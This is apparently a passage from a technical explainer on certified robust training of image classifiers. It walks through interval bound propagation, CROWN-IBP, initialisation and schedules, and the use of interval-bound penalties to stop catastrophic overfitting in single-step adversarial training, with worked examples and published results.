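| h₁ = x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| h₂ = x₁ + x₂ | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₁ − h₂ | −0.8 | 0.4 | −1.2 to −0.4 |

ReLU leaves both hidden intervals unchanged, since neither goes below zero. The output therefore equals (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂. Its true range is −1.0 to −0.6, which is half as wide as the IBP interval.

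The output can reach −1.2 only if h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1.2. But h₁ = 0 requires x₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 1.2 requires x₁ = 0.7, which can't both be true. Each hidden interval is correct, but the intervals don't capture the fact that both units depend on the same input.

If h₂ is the score for the correct class and h₁ for the wrong one, the worst-case scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so IBP certifies the answer with a margin of 0.4. The loss is 0.37 on the clean input, 0.44 in the true worst case and 0.51 under the IBP bound. For larger radii the IBP margin is 0.8 − 4ε, so IBP can certify this input only when ε is below 0.2, although the classifier is robust on it for any ε below 0.4.

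IBP's bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a square that a layer rotates by 45 degrees. IBP can describe only boxes aligned with the axes, and the smallest such box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square. Eight of these rotations return the square to where it began, but the IBP box is 16 times as wide.

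### One instability removed, another added

Catastrophic overfitting requires a training attack that the network can learn to resist without being robust. Pure IBP doesn't train against an attack, so it can't fail this way. If the IBP loss on a training image is low enough, then provably no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify that image.

Even a strong multi-step attack cannot provide this guarantee. Gowal and colleagues show an MNIST digit that a network still classified as an eight after 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts. An exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same radius of 0.1 that made the network classify the digit as a two.

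The guarantee holds image by image, however, so a network can still do much worse on test images than on training images. IBP also does not remove the weak training signal at large ε. The bound is exact for a linear model, so the earlier one-weight model of stalled training behaves the same way under IBP, and its best weight is still zero once ε exceeds 0.5. In a deep network, loose bounds can have much the same effect as a larger radius. If the bounds overstated the radius sixfold in the one-weight model, a true ε of 0.1 would act like 0.6, and the constant classifier would have the lowest bound even though a robust classifier exists.

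Real runs do get stuck like this. Morawiecki and colleagues used IBP to train a large network on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. Its clean error quickly fell to about 20%, but its verified error (100% minus certified accuracy) stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs because the bounds were too loose to certify anything. Even a classifier that always chose the same class by a clear margin would have had a verified error of 90%.

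### How fast random weights widen the bounds

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how much the intervals widen at each layer of an untrained network. Let n be a unit's fan-in (the number of inputs it receives), and let Δᵢ and dᵢ be the widths of a unit's interval in layer i before and after ReLU. Assume the weights are random, independent and symmetric around zero, and the constant terms are zero.

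In a linear layer, a unit's width is the sum of its n input widths, each multiplied by an absolute weight. On average:

E(Δᵢ) = n · E|Wᵢ| · E(dᵢ₋₁)

ReLU then halves the average width. To see why, reverse the sign of all of a unit's weights, which turns an interval from l to u into one from −u to −l. Both are equally likely, and after ReLU their widths always add up to u − l. For instance, the intervals −1 to 3 and −3 to 1 have widths of 3 and 1 after ReLU, which add up to the original width of 4. The average is therefore half the original width, so E(dᵢ) = ½E(Δᵢ). Combining the two steps gives the growth per layer:

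E(Δᵢ) / E(Δᵢ₋₁) = (n/2) · E|Wᵢ|

A value of 1 keeps the widths steady. The common Xavier method, in the form that Shi and colleagues used, draws weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. Their average absolute value is 1/(2√n), so the growth per layer is √n/4. For a convolution over 64 channels with a 3×3 filter, n is 576 and each layer widens the intervals sixfold. Shi and colleagues also measured the growth for other methods:

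| Initial weights | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Orthogonal | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming, Gaussian | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| IBP initialisation | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first three methods are designed for ordinary training. Kaiming initialisation, for example, keeps the ordinary signal about the same size from layer to layer. Interval widths grow much faster than that signal because they only add, while positive and negative contributions to the signal partly cancel.

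The factors multiply across layers. The largest CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues trained has six hidden layers, with fan-ins of 27, 576, 576, 1,152, 1,152 and 32,768. With Xavier weights, the product of the factors is about 150,000, so an input interval 16/255 wide (ε = 8/255) would be more than 9,000 wide at the last hidden layer. With the orthogonal weights they used, the product is about 2.5 million.

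These figures apply only at the start of a run, because the weights stop being independent after the first update. But they explain why starting at the full ε is so difficult. The widths are proportional to ε on average, so starting near zero keeps the bounds narrow until training has changed the weights.

### The κ and ε schedule

Gowal and colleagues train on a weighted sum of two losses:

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss at radius ε)

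κ starts at 1, so training begins as ordinary training, and gradually falls to ½. Meanwhile, ε rises from zero to its target. When ε is zero, the intervals have no width and the two losses are equal. With the weights of the worked example held fixed, the schedule would change the loss like this:

| Stage | κ | ε | Ordinary loss | IBP loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
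| Halfway | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| End | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Lowering κ slowly improves clean accuracy, and Gowal and colleagues found that training worked only if they raised ε slowly. On CIFAR-10, the ramp-up lasted 150 epochs. The final training radius can also exceed the test radius. They got their best MNIST network for tests at ε = 0.3 by training at ε = 0.4.

During training, the weights change so that the simple bound becomes tight. Gowal and colleagues showed this with a small network trained on 13 points in two dimensions. At first, the IBP box around the network's outputs was far larger than the region the outputs filled, but by the end of training it fitted closely.

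They then checked the tightness on full-sized networks with an exact but slow verifier based on mixed-integer programming. If neither this verifier nor a faster approximate one could settle an image within the time limit, the image counted as an error. The verified errors, in per cent, were:

| Dataset and radius | IBP bound alone | Slow verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21 | 8.05 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01 | 14.88 |
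| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88 | 49.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44 | 67.96 |

At the larger radii, the gap is less than half a point, so IBP could certify almost everything the slow verifier could. At 2/255, the gap is nearly six points, and an older method based on linear relaxations did better there.

This tightness is specific to IBP. CROWN, another verifier, usually gives much tighter bounds than IBP on ordinary networks, but it can give much looser ones on networks trained with IBP. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested such networks in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. On MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3, the verified error of one small network was 10.68% with IBP but 65.26% with CROWN.

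### The headline results and whether they held up

Gowal and colleagues reported that IBP reduced verified error relative to earlier methods, from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They also trained the first network with a meaningful certificate on ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels. Its verified error was 93.87% at ε = 1/255, compared with 99.9% for a constant classifier.

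Gowal and colleagues' gain on CIFAR-10 over the best previous result was about five points, not ten, because their own results table also lists an earlier method with a verified error of 73.33%. They also told Zhang and colleagues, whose team included two members of the original one, that the CIFAR-10 result had required an additional PGD training loss. Without that loss, the verified error was 72.91% with the slow verifier and 73.52% with IBP alone.

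The following results are all for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with IBP as the verifier:

| Training | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, IBP plus a PGD loss | 50.51 | 68.44 |
| Gowal and colleagues, IBP only | not given | 73.52 |
| Zhang and colleagues, κ falls from 1 to ½ | 49.01 | 72.68 |
| Zhang and colleagues, κ falls from 1 to 0 | 58.43 | 70.81 |
| Zhang and colleagues, κ = 0 throughout | 59.41 | 71.22 |
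| Shi and colleagues, IBP with batch normalisation | 53.80 | 67.01 |

Zhang and colleagues did not reproduce the CIFAR-10 figure with IBP alone, and their best run was more than two points worse. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the peer-reviewed version of the original paper, still reports 67.96%. Shi and colleagues later did slightly better using only IBP, but they had added batch normalisation to every layer. IBP alone can therefore reach the figure, but the original network and schedule don't seem to have done so without the PGD loss.

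Zhang and colleagues used the same schedule for κ and got a verified error of 8.47% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, close to the original 8.21%.

In their runs, lowering the final value of κ from ½ to 0 reduced verified error by about two points but raised clean error by more than nine.

### Tighter bounds during the ramp-up

If loose bounds at the start of training are the problem, a tighter bound should help until the weights have adapted. CROWN-IBP, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, works as follows:

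1. Run IBP forwards through the network to get limits for every hidden unit.
2. Replace each ReLU whose interval includes zero with two straight lines, one that is never below it and one that is never above it.
3. Starting from the output, substitute one layer at a time until the margin between two classes has a lower bound that is a linear function of the input.
4. Find the lowest value of that function in the box, which only requires moving each coordinate against the sign of its coefficient.

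Working back to the input preserves the link between units that share inputs. In the worked example at ε = 0.1, both ReLU units are always on, so the method finds the exact margin, 2x₂, and its exact minimum, 0.6.

At ε = 0.2, h₁ can lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.6. The line 0.75h₁ + 0.15 is never below ReLU(h₁) on that interval. The margin is therefore at least

(x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.15

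Its lowest value in the box is at x = (0.4, 0.2):

| ε | IBP margin | CROWN-IBP margin | True worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The full CROWN method works backwards from every hidden unit as well as from the output, which is far too slow for training large networks. CROWN-IBP works backwards only from the output, so the extra computation grows with the number of classes. In most experiments, training started with the CROWN-IBP bound and shifted gradually to the IBP bound during the ramp-up. The last phase used only the IBP bound, because tighter bounds can train worse at large ε.

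On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached a verified error of 66.94%, compared with 70.81% for the best of Zhang and colleagues' own IBP runs. On MNIST at 0.3, the verified errors were 7.02% for CROWN-IBP and 8.47% for IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they kept the CROWN-IBP bound throughout, CROWN-IBP reached 46.03%, compared with 55.19% for IBP.

They also tested how short the ramp-up could be, using ramps of 10 to 60 epochs on MNIST and 30 to 120 on CIFAR-10 with a range of smaller networks. When ramps were short and the loss had no ordinary component, IBP failed to converge reliably on some networks. CROWN-IBP did better than IBP at every ramp length. They reported the best, median and worst networks, which makes this good evidence about stability, since one well-chosen network could make an unstable method look stable.

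Shi and colleagues, however, found that a faster variant of CROWN-IBP, which combines the calculations for all classes, did worse than plain IBP. In 160-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, its verified error averaged 69.67%, compared with 67.01% for plain IBP. They say this variant usually needs a longer schedule. Their networks also had batch normalisation in every layer, which may have removed some of the problem that CROWN-IBP solves. CROWN-IBP made the ramp-up more reliable, but its best CIFAR-10 result still took 3,200 epochs of training.

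### Penalising wide intervals in hidden layers

Morawiecki and colleagues kept the IBP bound and the original schedule but added a penalty to the loss:

sum over all layers of ‖upper limits − lower limits‖²

With plain IBP, the training signal about wide intervals comes only from the output. The penalty gives each hidden layer its own signal, which should matter most early in training, when the output bounds are very loose.

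On CIFAR-10 with a nominal radius of 8/255, verified error was more than 20 percentage points lower than with plain IBP after 100 epochs, and clean error was similar. On SVHN, the advantage was about 20 points after 50 epochs and 10 after 100. The large CIFAR-10 network that had been stuck at 100% verified error also improved steadily.

A direct test of the dependence on the ramp-up raised ε 2.5 times as fast on MNIST, to a target of 0.4. Plain IBP failed to converge, and its hidden intervals never settled. Adding the penalty narrowed the intervals, and training succeeded. This is fairly good evidence that wide intervals were part of the cause of the failure rather than just a symptom, although it comes from one small network.

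The penalty speeds up training more clearly than it improves the final network. After full training, the small SVHN network's verified error was lower with the penalty than with IBP (53.97% against 60.87%), but the large network's was higher (59.16% against 52.37%). On MNIST at 0.4, the large network was also slightly worse with the penalty. Morawiecki and colleagues suspect that their large networks overfitted because they learned quickly and then kept training on a schedule made for a slower method. Another possible reason is that the penalty keeps its full weight to the end of training, when the network might do better with somewhat wider intervals.

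The 2019 preprint also claims a verified error of 60.12% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the smallest network, which would be far better than any other result here. This is hard to believe because, in the same table, a large network with only ordinary training has an error of 50.24% under PGD, whereas Gowal and colleagues measured 100% for ordinary training at this radius. The attack may have been weaker, or the effective radius may have been smaller than 8/255, for example if the limit applied to pixel values after rescaling. The version that Morawiecki and colleagues published in 2020 omits the table. The comparisons of training speed are less affected, because both methods presumably used the same settings.

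### Better initial weights and balanced units

Shi and colleagues changed both the starting weights and the training loss, with the aim of making a short ramp-up sufficient. Their IBP initialisation draws each weight from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

σ = √(2π) / n

The average absolute value of such a weight is σ√(2/π) = 2/n, so the growth per layer is (n/2)(2/n) = 1. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so the interval widths also add, which doubles them. Halving the weights after each connection cancels this doubling.

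The same small weights also shrink the ordinary signal. With normally distributed weights, each layer changes the signal's typical size by a factor of σ√(n/2) and the interval width by a factor of σn/√(2π). The second factor is √(n/π) times the first for any σ, or about 13.5 times at n = 576. The new weights keep the interval width steady but shrink the signal about 13.5-fold per layer, so the interval is as wide relative to the signal as before. Initialisation alone should therefore help little, and it did help little in their experiments.

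The second problem they identified is an excess of dead units, which can also stall adversarial training at large ε. IBP rewards dead units more directly than adversarial training does, because a unit whose upper bound is below zero has an interval of zero width after ReLU. The problem was more severe with short ramp-ups.

Their main remedy for dead units is batch normalisation in every layer. It computes a mean and a standard deviation from the clean images and uses them to shift and rescale each unit's values and bounds. This moves the intervals back towards zero, so fewer units are off for every allowed input. Earlier IBP networks used batch normalisation in only some layers or not at all.

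They also add two penalties during the ramp-up. One applies when the average interval in a layer is too wide compared with the input interval:

ReLU(τ − E(Δ₀)/E(Δᵢ))

Here Δ₀ is the width of the input interval. With τ = 0.5, a layer can have intervals up to twice as wide as the input's without a penalty. At four times the width, the penalty is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The other penalty applies when the units that are always on and the units that are always off contribute very unequally to the layer's mean and variance. Both penalties fade to zero as ε reaches its target, unlike the one Morawiecki and colleagues use.

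Shi and colleagues tested the components on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a seven-layer network. The shorter schedule had one epoch of ordinary training, 20 of ramp-up and 49 at full ε. The longer one had 1, 80 and 79. These are average verified errors over five runs, in per cent:

| Components | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP | 70.18 | 69.43 |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 71.12 | 69.21 |
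| Batch normalisation in every layer | 69.88 | 67.01 |
| The same, with IBP initialisation | 69.60 | 67.63 |
| The same, with both penalties but not the initialisation | 69.29 | 66.34 |
| All components | 68.81 | 65.58 |

In the longer runs, the full method lowered verified error by 3.9 points, of which batch normalisation accounts for 2.4. IBP initialisation alone made the average slightly worse, but it lowered the error by a further 0.8 points when both penalties were present. Shi and colleagues suggest that the shrunken signal hurts early training, while the initialisation also makes the width penalty easier to reduce.

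IBP initialisation still helped when used with batch normalisation, which rescales the signal and could have undone the initialisation completely, but the benefit was mostly early in training. In the first epoch, the logarithm of the ratio of the last layer's interval widths to the input's was 11.6 with IBP initialisation and 16.3 without it. A few epochs later, the values were 11.2 with it and 11.9 without it.

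Compared with earlier work, the savings are large:

| Method on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Total epochs | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| IBP with a PGD loss, Gowal and colleagues | 3,200 | 68.44 |
| CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues | 3,200 | 66.94 |
| Faster CROWN-IBP variant, published result | 2,000 | 66.62 |
| Shi and colleagues, average | 160 | 65.58 |
| Shi and colleagues, best run | 160 | 65.03 |

The earlier papers reported single results, so the average is the safer comparison, and it is still better than those results. Shi and colleagues estimate that training takes about 2.6 hours on one graphics card, while the 2,000-epoch run took about 58 card-hours. Unlike the newer networks, the older ones lacked full batch normalisation.

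The gains also appeared with two other architectures on CIFAR-10 and on other datasets. On MNIST at 0.4, the best run reached 10.82% in 70 epochs, compared with 12.06% for CROWN-IBP in 200. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, the best run reached 82.36% in 80 epochs, compared with an earlier result of 84.14% in 800.

A longer schedule still helps. Going from 70 to 160 epochs lowered the full method's verified error on CIFAR-10 by 3.2 points, but the ramp-up and the final phase both became longer, so this comparison doesn't show which one mattered. On Tiny-ImageNet, lengthening only the ramp-up from 10 epochs to 20, within the same total of 80, barely changed verified error, from 82.45% to 82.36%. The perturbation radius there is very small, though, and a longer ramp-up may matter more at 8/255.

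### What theory guarantees

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved that IBP training can reach zero certified error on the training data. Their theorem makes several assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and two output classes. Training changes only the hidden layer, and the output weights keep their random initial values.
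- Training minimises the logistic loss by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- No perturbation within the allowed radius can make two training inputs point in the same direction.
- The hidden layer is sufficiently wide and ε is sufficiently small.

Under these conditions, training reaches zero error with high probability. IBP then certifies every training example, so on those examples the certified accuracy equals the true robust accuracy, even though the bounds are loose at the start. The theorem does not cover accuracy on new data.

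The limit on ε is very restrictive. One of its terms is inversely proportional to the cube of the number of training examples and the 2.5th power of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, these two powers multiply to more than 10²². The theorem leaves some constants unspecified, but the radii it covers are almost certainly far below 8/255.

In ordinary training, theorems of this kind usually require only a wide enough network. Here, the proof gives no guarantee at any width if ε is above the limit, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of a possible limitation of IBP. Training may still succeed above the limit, and a different proof might guarantee it. The theorem also keeps ε at its target from the first step, so it covers only radii small enough to need no ramp-up and can't explain how a ramp-up helps at larger ones.

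## Adding interval bounds to adversarial training

An attack usually finds a loss below the true worst case, and IBP usually computes one above it. A training loss that mixes the two can lie anywhere in between, so one coefficient controls how far training moves from plain adversarial training towards IBP. Researchers first tried such mixtures to improve certified accuracy. They may also help single-step training, because a network can't lower the IBP part of the loss just by making the attack fail.

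### A weighted sum and a weighted product

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call a family of losses expressive if a coefficient α moves it continuously upwards from the attack loss at α = 0 to the IBP loss at α = 1. Two of their examples are MTL-IBP, a weighted sum, and Exp-IBP, a weighted product. If A is the attack loss and B the IBP loss, then:

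MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) · A + α · B

Exp-IBP loss = A¹⁻ᵅ · Bᵅ

Suppose the attack loss is 1, the IBP loss is 100 and α is 0.1. The sum is 0.9 + 10 = 10.9, while the product is 100 to the power of 0.1, or 1.58. The difference grows quickly as the bound gets looser:

| IBP loss | Sum, α = 0.1 | Product, α = 0.1 | Sum, α = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 10⁶ | 100,001 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
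| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 39.8 | 2.00 |

With an ordinary α, a very loose bound makes the sum enormous. An α of 10⁻¹⁶ keeps the sum manageable, but once the IBP loss has fallen to a million, the bound has almost no influence. The product avoids both problems. The sum weights the gradient of the IBP loss by α, while the product weights it by α(A/B)¹⁻ᵅ, so a loose bound counts for less. With α = 0.1, an adversarial loss A of 1 and an IBP loss B of 100, the weight is 0.1 in the sum and 0.0016 in the product.

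In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma and colleagues measured the IBP loss of untrained networks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 24/255. It averaged about 11,000 for a five-layer convolutional network (CNN-5), 870,000 for a seven-layer one (CNN-7) and 2.2 × 10¹⁶ for PreActResNet18, a deeper residual network common in research on single-step training. They also tuned the Exp-IBP and MTL-IBP losses for certified accuracy on PreActResNet18 at 8/255. IBP could certify almost 20% of validation images for the network trained with Exp-IBP, but practically none for the one trained with MTL-IBP. In the Exp-IBP run, the IBP loss on training images fell from more than 10¹⁷ in the first epoch to 2.67 in the second.

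### Small boxes and conflicting gradients

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) introduces SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole allowed region. SABR runs PGD, moves the resulting point inwards just far enough for the small box to fit inside the allowed region, and computes the IBP loss on the small box. For example, if a pixel is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and the small box has 40% of the full radius, an attack that ends at 0.6 gives a box from 0.52 to 0.60.

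Shrinking the box narrows the intervals more than proportionally. Trained networks tend to have more units off than on, and Müller and colleagues proved that in such networks the average width after a ReLU grows faster than the width before it. However, SABR's loss is no longer guaranteed to exceed the worst-case loss, because a worse input may lie outside the small box.

Fan and Li (2021), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, combine the gradients of the attack loss and the IBP loss instead of giving each loss a fixed weight. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, their method, AdvIBP, updates the network along the direction halfway between them. If the gradients conflict, it follows one of them after removing the part that would raise the other loss. Which loss has priority depends on FOSC, the measure of attack convergence. The required convergence becomes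 stricter during training, so the attack loss mostly has priority early on and the IBP loss later. AdvIBP computes the weight of each gradient from moving averages of past gradients, because weights that depend on the current batch would bias the update.

Fan and Li reported a verified error of 66.57% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly better than CROWN-IBP's 66.94%. MTL-IBP, which uses a weighted sum with a well-chosen α, later did better. *Expressive Losses* reported a verified error of 64.56% for MTL-IBP with a slower, more precise verifier, and 65.39% when verified with IBP alone at α = 0.5. Fan and Li had tried the same sum at α = 0.5 as a baseline and got a verified error of 73.78%. *Expressive Losses* attributes much of this gap to the initial weights and penalties of Shi and colleagues, which suggests that keeping the intervals narrow matters more than combining gradients in a special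 way.

### A cheaper penalty with absolute weights

IBP takes about two forward passes, which is a large addition to single-step training. De Palma and colleagues therefore proposed ForwAbs, a penalty that needs only one. It passes the width of the input box through the network using absolute weights, as IBP does, but leaves out the ReLUs:

widths after layer 1 = 2ε · |W₁| · **1**

widths after layer k = |Wₖ| · (widths after layer k − 1)

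Here **1** is a vector of ones. The training loss is the attack loss plus λ times the sum of the widths at the output.

ReLU can narrow an interval but never widen it, so the ForwAbs widths are upper bounds on the IBP widths. In the worked example from the previous section, both hidden units are always on at ε = 0.1, so both methods give an output width of 0.8. At ε = 0.2, ReLU cuts off part of one interval, so the IBP width is 1.4 while the ForwAbs width is 1.6. Both widths grow with the absolute weights, so reducing one tends to reduce the other.

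ForwAbs is much looser in deep networks. With random weights, each ReLU halves the average interval width, so ForwAbs starts out too wide by a factor of roughly two for every ReLU layer. Partly for this reason, λ has to be tiny, around 10⁻²⁴ in one PreActResNet18 experiment. Even so, ForwAbs reduced the IBP loss to about the same level as MTL-IBP did on that network at 8/255.

### Preventing collapse with FGSM

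De Palma and colleagues then tested whether MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs prevent catastrophic overfitting. They trained PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, using plain FGSM as the attack. Without any of these added terms, the network lost nearly all its robustness to PGD about halfway through training at a radius of 8/255, and by epoch 3 at 24/255. Each of the three terms prevented this at both radii.

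De Palma and colleagues tried several coefficients for each method, checked the results on test images, and plotted the successful run with the smallest coefficient. The plots therefore show that the terms can work, but give little evidence of how reliably they do. At 8/255, Exp-IBP prevented the collapse only when it reduced the IBP loss to an extremely low value, and the resulting network was less robust to PGD than those trained with either of the other terms. At 24/255, however, Exp-IBP produced the most robust network.

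The same three terms also prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 24/255 in a PreActResNet18 that used a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the kinks in ReLU networks.

De Palma and colleagues also took the single-step attack used to train most of the networks in the 2023 paper and trained on it alone, with the same CNN-7 architecture. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 0% on both MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 94.0% and 36.5% for the best published networks trained with a mixed loss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training on the attack alone did not collapse and gave 74.5%, compared with 69.3% for the best mixed loss. However, the published networks were tuned for certified accuracy, so a smaller α might have narrowed this gap.

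De Palma and colleagues could not apply pure IBP to PreActResNet18 on the 30-epoch schedule. The initial IBP loss was so high that, without a ramp-up or a cap on gradient size, runs ended in numerical errors.

Even the mixed losses benefited from a schedule. For MTL-IBP and ForwAbs, De Palma and colleagues raised both the coefficient and the radius of the bounds from zero over the first 25 epochs, while keeping the attack at full strength. In a test with N-FGSM, the schedule lowered MTL-IBP's best IBP loss from 44.5 to 9.9 because it allowed a much larger α. SABR's best IBP loss fell from 185.5 to 69.1. Accuracy against PGD dropped slightly, so a tighter bound did not make these networks more robust.

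### Results with N-FGSM

N-FGSM, which adds strong noise before its single step, is a harder baseline to beat than FGSM, but it can still collapse at large radii. De Palma and colleagues added each term to N-FGSM and tuned the coefficient for AutoAttack accuracy on validation images at 24/255. The test results on CIFAR-10 at that radius, in per cent, were:

| Network | Exp-IBP | ForwAbs | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
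|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 15.8 |
| CNN-7 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| CNN-5 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 15.3 |

PGD-5 and PGD-10 here mean training with five and ten attack steps. Training with either added term beat PGD-5 on every network, and Exp-IBP matched PGD-10 on the shallowest one. On PreActResNet18, though, the advantage over PGD-5 is about the size of the variation between runs, so the evidence is stronger for the two shallower networks. All of these scores are low, given that a constant classifier would get 10%.

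Training CNN-5 with N-FGSM alone did not cause collapse, but adding Exp-IBP made the network considerably more robust. Preventing collapse therefore can't explain all of the benefit.

The coefficients tuned for 24/255 also helped at 20/255, but on PreActResNet18 they greatly reduced robustness at 12/255. Setting the coefficient to zero there would have recovered plain N-FGSM, so the drop comes more from not adapting the coefficient to the radius than from the method itself.

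Keeping the best epoch of an N-FGSM run might be a less compute-intensive remedy. De Palma and colleagues tested this on PreActResNet18 by choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy against 50-step PGD on held-out images. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255, the chosen N-FGSM networks averaged 12.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.4% for Exp-IBP and 15.0% for ForwAbs. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, N-FGSM with early stopping averaged 4.3%, slightly above the other two, so the added terms had no clear advantage over early stopping on that dataset.

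The tuning also proved uncertain in this experiment. With a new split of the data, some ForwAbs runs showed signs of collapse at the previously chosen λ, so De Palma and colleagues had to raise it a hundredfold.

#### Other datasets

On CIFAR-100, all three terms prevented collapse in PreActResNet18 at radii of 20/255 and above, but they reduced average robustness at every radius below 24/255. Shallower networks improved the trade-off, but Exp-IBP and ForwAbs still did not beat PGD training. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes, and also suspect that PreActResNet18 lacks the capacity to be robust while keeping its intervals narrow.

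On SVHN, N-FGSM never collapsed at the radii De Palma and colleagues tried. ForwAbs gave small but consistent gains, and Exp-IBP made almost no difference. MTL-IBP caused a collapse at a radius of 12/255. Its α was 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the IBP loss stayed high, as expected when a weighted sum includes an enormous bound. The team dropped MTL-IBP from their remaining experiments.

They also compared the interval-based terms with ELLE, a penalty from Rocamora and colleagues (2024) that encourages the loss to be linear between random points in the box. On CIFAR-10, the interval-based terms matched or beat ELLE at radii of 20/255 and above. On CIFAR-100, ELLE was much more robust at every radius. If the aim is only to stop collapse, a direct penalty on nonlinearity may be safer on harder datasets.

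#### Run times

N-FGSM with MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP took slightly less time per epoch than PGD-5, and PGD-10 took almost twice as long as PGD-5. ForwAbs added very little time to N-FGSM. ELLE was slightly faster than Exp-IBP and considerably slower than ForwAbs on the graphics card used, although its speed depends heavily on the hardware. These times do not include the search for a coefficient, which can take many runs.

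### Longer training on a shallower network

De Palma and colleagues also trained CNN-7 for 160 epochs, with ε rising from zero over roughly the first half. This schedule also capped the size of the gradients, and for Exp-IBP and pure IBP it included the early penalties of Shi and colleagues. Pure IBP worked here. The AutoAttack accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
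|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.9 | 17.6 | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 38.4 | 20.7 | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| IBP alone | 29.4 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| PGD-5 | 37.3 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| PGD-10 | 40.1 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 6.2 |

N-FGSM collapsed in most runs at 16/255 and in practically all of them at 24/255, even though the ramp-up brought ε to its target only halfway through training. This partly fills the gap in the evidence on whether a schedule can prevent catastrophic overfitting. The ramp-up did not prevent the failure, but it may have delayed it, since there were no matching runs without a ramp-up for comparison.

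Surprisingly, IBP alone was 1.6 points more robust than PGD-10 at 24/255, even though it never trained on an attack. That difference is larger than the uncertainty in either average, but the 0.6-point difference at 16/255 is not. IBP's clean accuracy at 24/255 was only 23.5%, compared with 40.0% for PGD-10. At 8/255, IBP was almost 11 points less robust than PGD-10, so the result holds only for large radii.

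On CIFAR-10, using PGD-5 instead of N-FGSM inside Exp-IBP raised its accuracy at 24/255 from 14.8% to 16.5%, so the bound and a stronger attack can complement each other. On CIFAR-100, De Palma and colleagues found no such benefit, and PGD training performed clearly better.

Earlier comparisons at 8/255 made certified training look better because their baselines were weaker. CTBench, a benchmark by Mao and colleagues, reported 36.1% for SABR and 35.9% for ten-step PGD training on CNN-7. N-FGSM alone scored 37.8% on the same architecture with the settings De Palma and colleagues used, so choosing a good weight decay or learning rate can matter more than adding a bound.

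### Is it the bound or the regularisation?

Interval bounds could prevent catastrophic overfitting in two ways. A tight bound limits the loss on every perturbation of an image, including those that FGSM misses. Penalising wide intervals could also make the network smoother, even if the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

Most of the evidence on PreActResNet18 favours the second explanation. In the FGSM experiment, MTL-IBP and ForwAbs prevented collapse without giving meaningful certified accuracy. ForwAbs can't even detect that a particular image is vulnerable, because its widths depend only on ε and the network's layers.

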